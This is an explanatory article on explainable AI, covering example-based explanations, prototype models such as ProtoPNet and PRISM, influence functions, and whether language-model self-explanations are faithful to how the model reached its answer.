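# Explanations by example and in words from AI models: when they help users and when they mislead

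## What do explanations by example and in words claim to explain?

An AI model that learns from data usually gives an answer without reasons that a person could check. It calculates the answer from thousands or billions of numbers, and seeing the calculation wouldn't help a user understand it. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such answers understandable. Many of its methods score the features of an input, showing, for example, that a patient's age counted for more than his cholesterol. Two other kinds of explanation are closer to the ones people give each other. An explanation by example shows the user other cases, usually ones the model learned from. An explanation in words gives reasons, and is called a self-explanation when a model writes it about its own output.

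### Three explanations of one answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave language models short descriptions of patients from a public dataset and asked whether each patient had heart disease. One patient is a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that is not typical of heart trouble. His blood sugar, cholesterol, blood pressure and resting ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) are normal. Exercise does not bring on angina, but one stretch of the heart trace, the ST segment, is flat. Suppose a model answers that he does not have heart disease, and his doctor wants to know why.

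One reply would be a similar past patient, another man in his forties with similar pain and a normal ECG, who turned out to be healthy. The doctor could instead see the past patients whose records most influenced the model's answer, some of whom might not resemble her patient at all. Or she could get a written explanation: his ECG is normal, he has no angina on exertion and his blood pressure is fine, so heart disease is unlikely.

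Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers it contains. The model receives cases with known outcomes, and a formula called the loss measures how far the model's output is from each outcome. If the model gives a sick patient a 10 per cent chance of being sick, the loss on that patient is high. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how quickly the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Training shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many times, so the effects of past patients are mixed together in the final parameters.

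A neural network also turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, on the way to an answer. Inputs that the network treats alike have embeddings that are close together. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. It can therefore read the man's description as ordinary prose, give a verdict and then give reasons for it, without a separate component for explanations.

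Finding a similar patient requires deciding what counts as similar. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that comparing patients on raw data such as age and cholesterol reveals something about the data but little about the model. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed a method for medicine that avoids this problem by using the trained model itself to measure distance. In a neural network, that can mean comparing the numbers in the last layer before the answer, so that two patients are neighbours if the network treats them alike. The doctor still has to work out which shared features made the model treat them as similar, and she may get this wrong. Poché and colleagues note that a viewer who sees two red, round things may think the model matched them on colour when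 it matched them on shape.

An influential example is a training case whose removal would have noticeably changed the model's output, and it need not resemble the new case. Koh and Liang (2017) studied such examples in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. With a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s, they found training images of a 7 that made the model less inclined to read a new 7 correctly. A search for similar images would have counted these as support for reading it as a 7. Koh and Liang also found that training cases with a high loss, which the model fits badly, have more influence on the prediction. For the man with chest pain, one of the most influential cases might be another man of his age with equally good readings who did have heart disease, and whose record made the model less inclined to give the answer it did.

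*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that when a user asks a model for an explanation in words of an answer it has given, the model runs again with that answer included in its input and samples text that has the form of a justification. The paper concludes that this text is not an explanation at all. Its description of the procedure seems right, but the procedure alone can't support so strong a conclusion. Both runs use the same parameters, and whatever made one fact about the patient decisive in the first run could still affect the second. Experiments have to establish whether it does.

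### Two meanings of "why"

The doctor's question is ambiguous. She may be asking why the man is probably healthy or why the model output that answer. The word "because" can introduce an answer to either question.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes justifications from introspective explanations. "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" is a justification, because it ties the label to something visible in the picture. An introspective explanation would be that this is a Western Grebe because filter 2, one of the network's internal pattern detectors, has a high activation. Hendricks and colleagues built a system that produces justifications, which they considered more useful to people who know little about computer vision. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) reports an earlier version of the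 distinction from Sørmo and colleagues, who separated transparency (how the system reached its answer) from justification (why the answer is a good one).

Ordinary chatbots give explanations that justify their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on users in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, and say that the supporting details describe why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. People's own written explanations also justify answers. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed datasets in which people explain the right label for an input. In one item, a sentence about a white race dog running on a track and another about a white race dog running around his yard are labeled "contradiction". The human explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. This would be true even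 if a model arrived at "contradiction" in a quite different way.

Examples can be evidence about the case, the model, or both, which makes them harder to interpret than they seem. If a doctor searches raw records for a similar patient and sees his real diagnosis, she has evidence about her own patient, much as she would from a colleague's anecdote. If the search uses the model's embeddings, she also learns something about the model from the match. Influential examples are evidence only about the model, specifically its history. Koh and Liang write that most methods explain a prediction in terms of the finished model, while theirs examines where the model came from.

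### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the two terms that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A third property, factual correctness, is whether the explanation's statements about the world are true. It needs separate treatment because explanations from language models often contain errors, as Kim and colleagues note. An example can also be factually incorrect, if the past patient's recorded diagnosis was wrong.

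The heart disease case shows how faithfulness differs from plausibility and factual correctness. Mayne and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with two patients whose descriptions differ only in age but who get different answers from the model. Suppose the model likewise calls the man in our case healthy at 45 and sick at 65, with every other reading the same. The paragraph about his ECG, exercise test and blood pressure gives medically sound reasons that a doctor would probably accept, so it is plausible and factually correct. But it leaves out his age, the one thing known to have changed the answer. A different paragraph might say that he is under fifty and that people under fifty do not get heart disease. The second claim is false, and no doctor would believe it, but this paragraph comes much closer to explaining why the model's answer changed.

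The flip does not prove that the ECG played no part, since a bad ECG might have changed the answer too. So the written explanation is only partly unfaithful, because of what it omits. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that partial faithfulness is normal. An explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so the two will always differ on some inputs. They think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

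They also argue that nobody can assess an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. A person who could tell whether it matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. When people rate explanations, they rate plausibility. Comparing an explanation with the right answer to the task does not measure faithfulness either, because wrong outputs need faithful explanations as much as right ones do. Mistaking plausibility for faithfulness can do real damage. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

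It is less obvious how a past patient could be a faithful or unfaithful explanation, since a patient's record doesn't describe the model. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) applies the idea to examples as well. One of its two measures is consistency, the degree to which cases that get the same explanation also get the same prediction. If one past patient serves as the explanation for a hundred new ones, and the model calls ninety of them healthy and ten sick, the explanation's consistency is 0.9 for each of the ninety and 0.1 for each of the ten. The doctor of one of those ten is shown a "similar" patient who is mostly used to explain the opposite prediction. Consistency depends on which patients come in, so the same method could do well in one hospital and badly in another.

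### Whether it helps

An explanation can be wrong about how a model works and still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with it because the sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Something less extreme could happen in the surgery. The paragraph about the ECG leaves out what influenced the model's answer, but it gives the doctor true facts that bear on whether the man is ill, and she can weigh them herself. The crude sentence about men under fifty might also help her by making her distrust the answer.

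One measure of usefulness is simulatability, which is how well an observer who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. The doctor sees the man's case, the verdict and the reasons, then guesses what the model will output for the same man at 65. Reasons that mention age should help her. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) use simulatability to capture usefulness, but they also relay the view that it is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model standing in for one. It seems to fall between usefulness and faithfulness. Because an observer often guesses well without an explanation, Mayne and colleagues compare guesses with and without one. Their normalized simulatability gain is the improvement as a share of the improvement possible.

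Someone who can predict a model's answers perfectly may still not know whether they are right, which is what matters to the doctor. Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong answers, while appropriate reliance means accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. If a model is right about 80 patients in 100 and the doctor accepts every answer, she is right about 80 and wrong about 20. An explanation that only makes her more willing to agree cannot improve on that. To do better, an explanation has to make her more likely to reject the model's answer when it is wrong than when it is right.

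### Where the two kinds came from

Researchers taught models to write explanations largely by training them on text written by people. For each of 11,788 bird photographs, Hendricks and colleagues used five sentences that people had written to describe the bird, not to explain a classification. Their training also rewarded sentences from which a second model could recover the species. The text mentioned a red eye because that feature distinguishes a grebe from an albatross, whether or not the classifier had relied on it. In *e-SNLI*, the source of the race dog example, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added human-written explanations to a large set of sentence pairs, then trained models to produce similar explanations. By 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović had counted 65 datasets of textual explanations, over 90 per cent of them written by human annotators. This kind of training favours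 the first meaning of "why", because a model that learns from people's justifications of right answers learns to justify answers. Jacovi and Goldberg single out text generators trained this way as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

Explanation by example is older and grew out of a theory of how people think. In case-based reasoning, a system solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and reusing its solution. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) illustrates this with a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks ago, and traces the idea to Roger Schank's 1982 work on memory and reminding. One early system, Phyllis Koton's CASEY (1989), dealt with heart failure. Because these systems based their solutions on the old case, showing it to users explained the solution about as faithfully as any explanation can.

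That changed when researchers began using cases to explain models that do not reason from cases. Around the time of the paper by Caruana and colleagues, a Korean group paired neural networks with case retrieval over the same data, so that the network made the prediction and the retrieved cases explained it. Keane and Kenny reviewed 1,102 search results for such pairings and found only 21 distinct systems in twenty years, from groups that often did not know of each other's work. The approach was appealing because human experts also argue from precedent, which was supposed to make it naturally transparent. Keane and Kenny add that researchers had not always tested this on users, and call user evaluation an unwelcome and much-ignored issue.

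## How do prototypes work, and do people see the likeness?

The simplest explanation by example is the nearest neighbour, the training case whose embedding is closest to that of the new case. A program can search for one with any trained neural network. The method's weakness is that this search is not part of the network's own calculation, so the network would have given the same answer without it, even if the two embeddings are close.

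Nearest neighbours also change with every query. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) gives this as a reason to choose typical cases in advance and use them as prototypes. A doctor could study thirty well-chosen past patients once and refer back to them, whereas with nearest neighbours she would have to study a different past patient for each new one.

### Choosing cases that stand for a dataset

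Poché and colleagues describe k-medoids methods, which choose prototypes by sorting the data into clusters and taking a real case from the centre of each. Choosing only central cases leaves out unusual ones. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore also selects "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly.

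MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two collections of points are. MMD-critic looks for the prototypes that make its square as small as possible. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) writes it out for m prototypes z and n data points x:

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here k is a kernel, a function that returns a high number when two cases are similar and a low one when they differ. The first term is the average similarity of the prototypes to one another, so redundant prototypes raise the total. The second is twice their average similarity to the data, which lowers the total. The third depends only on the data. A greedy search starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that lowers the total most.

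For example, five past patients might fall into two groups, three with one pattern of readings and two with another, where k is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. A single prototype from the larger group gives a total of 0.32, and one from the smaller group gives 0.72, so the search picks its first prototype from the larger group. Adding a second patient from that group would leave the total at 0.32. Adding one from the smaller group lowers it to 0.02, so that patient becomes the second prototype.

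The method finds criticisms by scoring each case with a witness function, which is the gap between the case's average similarity to the data and its average similarity to the prototypes. A large gap means the prototypes over- or under-represent that region of the data. An added term keeps the criticisms from all coming from the same region.

All this describes a dataset. If k compares embeddings, the result also shows which cases the model groups together, but the model still doesn't use the prototypes to make predictions.

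### A classifier built out of prototypes

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built the prototypes into the network. Their model, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), identifies 200 bird species in the same photographs that Hendricks and colleagues had used with written descriptions. Its prototypes are parts of birds, such as a head or a wing bar.

A convolutional network, a standard kind of neural network for images, first turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that represents roughly the corresponding patch of the photograph. The model also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length.

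For every prototype, the model computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small positive number ε prevents division by zero. When d² is large, the fraction is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. As d² shrinks, the score rises towards log(1/ε), which is about 9.2 if ε is 0.0001. The model keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so a head prototype scores well if a matching patch appears anywhere in the photograph. The model then computes a weighted sum of the prototype scores for each species, and a formula called softmax turns these sums into probabilities.

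Chen and colleagues give two scores for a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. The best match with a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head scores 3.954, and the best match with a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. Suppose that these were the only prototypes and the only species. When training starts, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With ε at 0.0001, the whole prediction looks like this:

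| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Points for clay-coloured | Points for Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow's head | 0.019 | 3.954 | +3.954 | −1.977 |
| Brewer's sparrow's head | 0.31 | 1.447 | −0.724 | +1.447 |
| Total | | | 3.231 | −0.530 |

Softmax turns these totals into a probability of about 98 per cent for the clay-coloured sparrow. Later in training the negative weights shrink towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on arguments of the form "it is this species because it is not that one". If those weights were exactly zero, the totals would be 3.954 and 1.447, and the probability would be about 92 per cent.

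Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. The loss penalises wrong answers, and it is lower when every training photograph has some patch near a prototype of its own species and no patch near the prototypes of others. At this point a prototype is only a point in the embedding space, with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, moves each prototype onto the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of its species. The prototype is then identical to the embedding of a real patch, which a user can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a little, photographs that the model classified correctly by a wide enough margin keep their labels. The third stage readjusts only the weights of the final sum.

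ProtoPNet shows the user something like a scoring sheet. For a red-bellied woodpecker, one row compares the bird's head with a prototypical head and gives a similarity of 6.499, and another compares its wing with a prototypical wing and gives 4.392. The model multiplies each similarity by its weight and adds the results to get the species' score. Across six base networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary version of the same network, and with two of them it was higher.

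### Prototypes in a language model

This scheme is harder to apply to chatbots, which produce text. A language model must score every possible next piece of text, and a ProtoPNet-style final layer would need a separate weight for every combination of prototype and piece. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient arrangement, called PRISM, in *Prototype Language Models*.

An ordinary language model ends its calculation with a hidden state z, an embedding of the text so far. A large matrix W then converts z into the output scores, or logits. PRISM keeps both but adds a step between them. It compares z with each stored prototype by the angle between them, discards all but a handful of the closest (16 in the standard small model), and adds those up in proportion to their similarity a. The sum never equals z exactly, and the difference is the residual r. Since W acts on each part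 separately, the output scores split the same way:

output scores = W r + a₁ W p₁ + a₂ W p₂ + …

Each product W p is a fixed list of the pieces of text that prototype p favours or disfavours. Ley and colleagues give an example from a model trained on simple children's stories. The model is predicting the next word in a passage where something broken "can be fixed with a little". One active prototype, which responds to stock phrases, mostly favours "bit". A second, associated with practical action, favours "help". A third favours "love", "care" and "kindness", and its neighbouring training passages are about care, effort and creativity.

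Ablations in the same small model show fairly well how much the residual matters. Removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64, so the typical probability of the correct next piece fell by nearly half. Removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08, which cut that probability by a factor of about 3,000. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the prototypes, but a user who reads only the prototypes misses a part that matters.

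PRISM uses two extra loss terms instead of a hard projection. They pull each prototype towards a nearby hidden state from the training text and each hidden state towards a nearby prototype, but a prototype doesn't have to match any training example exactly. Ley and colleagues argue that a prototype works better as the centre of a neighbourhood, because a single passage has only one next word while a hidden state represents many plausible ones. In their larger models, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest training state ranged from about 0.94 to 1.00, where 1 means the same direction. The passages a user sees therefore have hidden states close to the prototype used in the calculation, whereas in ProtoPNet the displayed patch has exactly the embedding used.

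The models ranged from 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters and learned from up to 50 billion tokens (pieces of text). On standard tests they either beat ordinary models of matching size or stayed within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. These models are small by current standards, and it is not yet known whether large ones would also perform about as well as their ordinary counterparts. Adding prototypes to an already trained model worked less well, leaving the prototypes much further from real training states than when the whole model learned with them from the start. Ley and colleagues also report that suppressing a prototype can remove an unwanted behaviour without further training, and that the design makes gradient-based attribution to training data about 500 times faster. Two of the four authors work for Guide Labs, a company that builds models of this kind, and Ley began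 the work as an intern there.

### Are prototypes faithful by design?

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, count prototype models among intrinsically interpretable models, which they describe as faithful by design. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the models that followed ProtoPNet, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture and need no experiment, but the third depends on what the model learns in training and could be false.

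PRISM's claim is weaker even in principle, because part of each prediction comes from the residual. The parts of a prediction add up exactly, but they would do so even if the prototypes were random, because Ley and colleagues define the residual as whatever the prototypes leave over. The evidence that the prototypes are not random comes from the ablations and from the prototypes' closeness to real text.

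People can follow the last step, from the matched prototypes to the model's answer. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, showed online workers the ten strongest matches for an image, each with its relative strength and a number in place of the species' name, and asked which number the model had chosen. For ProtoPNet, the workers were right 96 per cent of the time, but they could have done this by tallying the numbers without looking at the birds. The test also left out images for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's answer. This exclusion matters for ProtoPool, a variant whose species share prototypes, because only 12 per cent of its decisions stayed the same with ten prototypes. Workers correctly guessed 49 per cent of ProtoPool's answers.

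The scoring sheet does not show why a patch and a prototype have nearby embeddings, because the convolutional layers that produce the embeddings are as opaque in ProtoPNet as in any other network. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a white pelican prototype, a patch with a white neck and an orange beak. A viewer cannot tell whether a match depends on the white, the orange or the shape of the beak. To find out, they altered one property of the photograph at a time (hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture) and measured how far the similarity score fell. In one case, a greenish patch from a spotted catbird matched a patch of a very different colour on another species. Hue was unimportant, and the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, apparently because both birds had a dotted pattern. A user who took the prototype to mean "green" would have misunderstood the model, even though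 the scoring sheet accurately records the model's last step.

The boxes around the patches can mislead too. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* that a cell of the 7 by 7 grid draws on a larger area of the photograph than the box suggests. Davoodi and colleagues also found boxes that were too large and included part of the bird when the model's actual match lay in the background.

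Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, turned this worry into a testable condition. They argue that for ProtoPNet's explanations to make sense to people, the model must rate two image patches as similar exactly when a person would. They then tried to make the condition fail in both directions, with patches that only the model would rate as similar and patches that only a person would.

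For the first attack, the researchers added noise to photographs to make a prototype match the wrong place. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255, which is too little for people to see. A prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the clean photograph, but after the noise was added it matched the stomach with a higher score. In their examples the species label stayed correct, so a user could not have noticed the attack from the answer. They counted an attack as successful if it moved any one of the five strongest prototypes to any other place. By this generous count, it worked on 99.5 per cent of 200 photographs with one base network and on 93.0 per cent with another. Training the model on such noise cut the rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but accuracy dropped by about 20 percentage points.

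Noise like this does not arise by accident, so I would put more weight on the second attack.

 

Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. A similar mismatch could easily occur in practice when training images come from different sources. Compression leaves faint traces that people barely notice, and the model learned to use them as clues to the species. With one base network, accuracy was 80 per cent on test photographs compressed in the same way and 45 per cent on the originals. Similarity scores also fell sharply between patches that look the same to a person. The display gave no useful hint of these problems, because it still matched bird parts with bird parts. Compressing random photographs during training restored the accuracy and made the scores steadier, but did not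 completely solve the problem. A viewer looking at birds may notice that something is wrong, but Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where a doctor might be relying on the model to show her which patterns matter.

### What people see

Those experiments show that the two kinds of likeness can differ, but studies with people are needed to find out how often they do on ordinary images. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran the first such studies of ProtoPNet and of ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They recruited 50 online workers for each study and asked them to rate how similar each prototype was to the patch it had matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the workers' ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, which is almost no relationship. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were negative, at −0.25 and −0.52,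 but neither was statistically significant. Their p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are what one would expect from only about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence either way.

The workers also often found the matches persuasive when the prediction was wrong. They believed 54 per cent of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, compared with 73 per cent of its correct ones. The matches did help workers somewhat in telling species apart. When workers saw unnamed explanations for four candidate species side by side, they picked the right one 54.5 per cent of the time for birds that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, and 33.8 per cent of the time for ProtoTree. Chance would give 25 per cent.

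Davoodi and colleagues object that the HIVE study hid the model's scores, used the misleading rectangles, and relied on a rating scale whose steps people interpret differently. In their own study, workers saw two matches from different models, each showing a prototype and the patch it had matched, and chose the match whose prototype and patch were more alike. Over 1,156 pairs, workers preferred ProtoPNet's matches 64 per cent of the time. Only TesNet, a variant that forces the prototypes of one class to differ from each other, did better, at 72 per cent.

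A comparison like this produces a winner even if every option is bad, so Davoodi and colleagues ran a second version with 1,984 new pairs, in which workers could also answer "both" or "none". TesNet still came first, but workers accepted only 43 per cent of its matches as similar. ProtoPNet got 40 per cent, and the other methods between 31 and 37. The matches involved the prototypes that mattered most to each classification, so marginal prototypes don't explain the low scores. Workers could usually tell what a prototype showed but had more trouble seeing it in the new image. They accepted 66 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 95 per cent of TesNet's as identifying parts of the subject.

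A smaller study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues suggests that people can often identify a class from its prototypes even when they find few of them totally useful. Fifteen people looked at prototypes for ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles, and guessed the class. They were right 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree, yet they found only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. A single patch showing a whole snowmobile can be enough to identify the class, even if the other nine are uninformative. With so few people the percentages are rough, but they fit the researchers' own inspection, which found that five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the western grebe showed the neck.

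### Mixed prototypes and how to split them

One problem is that a prototype can respond to several different things. Projection ties it to a single patch, so users naturally assume it stands for whatever that patch shows. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested whether prototypes matched the same body part across photographs, using annotations of 15 body parts rather than people's opinions. They called a prototype consistent if its match contained the same body part in at least 80 per cent of the test photographs of its species. Between 15 and 32 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes met this standard, depending on the base network.

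Fixing this defect does not seem to require giving up accuracy. Huang and colleagues changed the architecture so that the later layers preserve more information about where things are in the picture and each prototype contributes only to its own species. Between 57 and 72 per cent of prototypes then passed, and accuracy rose. Knowing that two pictures match on the same body part still doesn't explain why they match, since two heads can match on texture or on colour.

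In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) let users split prototypes that mix two concepts. They worked with PIP-Net, a later model that illustrates each prototype with ten patches, so a user can see when one mixes heads and wings, for example. The user sorts the patches into concept A, concept B or something else. The program then duplicates the prototype and trains each version to respond to one concept, keeping almost everything else in the network frozen. The split changes the model itself, not just its explanations, so the model uses the new prototypes in later predictions.

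Fifty-four people tried it, 18 for each of three sets of images. They judged 92 per cent of the bird prototypes inconsistent, 86 per cent of the car prototypes and 71 per cent of the pet prototypes. Those figures are weak evidence about prototypes in general, because the researchers had selected the ten in each set that looked most mixed to their software. The results after splitting are more informative. Users rated 80 to 88 per cent of the split prototypes more consistent than before, and accuracy on the birds stayed at 84.3 per cent. But these users had just done the sorting themselves, and they had no unsplit prototypes to rate for comparison.

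Users also had to agree on what belonged together. Their sorting matched in nearly nine cases out of ten for birds and cars, but in only half for cats and dogs, possibly because those prototypes mixed more than two concepts. A model whose prototypes made sense to one user could look inconsistent to another who grouped things differently.

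## Which training examples shaped an output, and can they be found?

Unlike a prototype or a nearest neighbour, an influential example is chosen for its effect on the model during training, not for its resemblance to the new case. The doctor with the heart disease patient could pick any past patient and ask how different the model's answer would be if that patient's record had been left out of the training data.

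A developer can measure how a training example affected an answer with a leave-one-out test, which means deleting the example, retraining the model and comparing the loss on the answer before and after. Loss is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. If the loss rises without the example, the example supported the answer, and if it falls, the example counted against it. But scoring every example this way takes one retraining per example, and a language model may learn from billions of sentences. Training data attribution methods score training examples by how much they contributed to an output. The best known, influence functions, estimate the leave-one-out result without retraining.

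### From retraining to a formula

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks. The method calculates how the model would change if a training example's weight changed very slightly, then extrapolates to removing the example.

Let θ be the model's parameters, L(z, θ) the loss on an example z, and R(θ) the average loss over all n training examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R. If z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Since z already has a weight of 1/n in the average, setting ε to −1/n removes z.

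At the lowest point of a smooth loss the gradient is zero. If the extra weight moves the parameters by Δ, then at the new lowest point

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small move, the new gradient is roughly the old gradient plus the curvature times Δ. The curvature of R is the Hessian, H, a table of how fast each component of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. The old gradient of R is zero, which leaves

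ε∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0

Koh and Liang drop ε∇²L, the example's own contribution to the curvature, because it hardly matters when ε is tiny. Solving for Δ with ε = −1/n gives the parameter change from deleting z:

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the output in question turns this into a change in that loss:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

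The last factor, the training example's gradient, gives the direction and strength of the example's effect on the parameters, and it is almost zero if the model already fits the example perfectly. The first gradient shows which parameter changes matter for this output, so an example that only affects irrelevant parameters scores zero. H⁻¹ accounts for how sharply the loss on the other examples rises as the parameters move. Deleting one example shifts the parameters very little in directions where that loss rises sharply, but can shift them a long way where it is nearly flat.

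When Koh and Liang left this resistance term out of their analysis of a handwritten-digit model, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model classify a new 7 correctly, and every 1 seemed to hurt. They would have missed the training 7s that were harmful.

In a second experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They first removed 20 of the 24 young children from the data. Three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. The reason wasn't obvious from its learned weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But in the influence scores for one misjudged child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

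### A model with four data points

The formula is easiest to check on a model with one parameter. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on each is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, which is 3. Without the 6 the mean is 2, so removing it actually shifts θ by −1.

The gradient of the loss on a data point is θ − x, which is −3 for the 6. The curvature is 1 for every point, so H is 1. The influence function therefore predicts a shift of ¼ × 1 × (−3) = −0.75.

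The missing quarter comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Deleting the 6 removes both its pull on θ and its contribution to the curvature, but the formula accounts only for the lost pull. With three of the four points left, the curvature falls from 1 to ¾, and dividing −0.75 by ¾ gives exactly −1.

With a million data points, the same error would be one part in a million. The error becomes serious again when many examples are removed at once. Removing both the 3 and the 6 lowers the mean to 1.5, a shift of −1.5. The two separate predictions add up to only −0.75, because the 3 equals the mean and so contributes nothing. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn about this problem and add a second-order correction, which brought the estimates for linear models closer to the true values.

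Converting the shift into a change in loss introduces another error. When the model predicts a new value of 5, its loss is 2 with the 6 in the data and 4.5 without it, a rise of 2.5. The formula gives a rise of 1.5, so it correctly shows that the 6 helped the prediction but underestimates how much.

### What real networks break

The estimates work well on simple models. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier on 55,000 images of digits, and for the 500 most influential images, the predicted changes closely matched those from retraining. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images, but in that test they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch.

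In such small settings, a single example can also be decisive. Koh and Liang took a large pretrained network and retrained only its top layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. They then tried to flip its prediction for each of the 591 test pictures it had classified correctly. Each time, they started from the original training set and used influence to alter one training picture, too slightly for a person to notice. This flipped the prediction in 335 of the 591 cases.

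The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train large networks to convergence, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The formula fails if any direction is flat. Suppose the model of four data points stored its estimate as the sum of two parameters, a + b. Raising a by 10 and lowering b by 10 would leave the estimate unchanged, so the curvature in that direction would be zero, and inverting H would mean dividing by zero.

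The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that this is equivalent to penalising any move away from the trained parameters. Damping makes the formula solvable, but the result describes a model that stays close to those parameters, whereas a retrained model can end up further away. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore treat a sentence's influence as how much the existing model would respond to extra weight on that sentence, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

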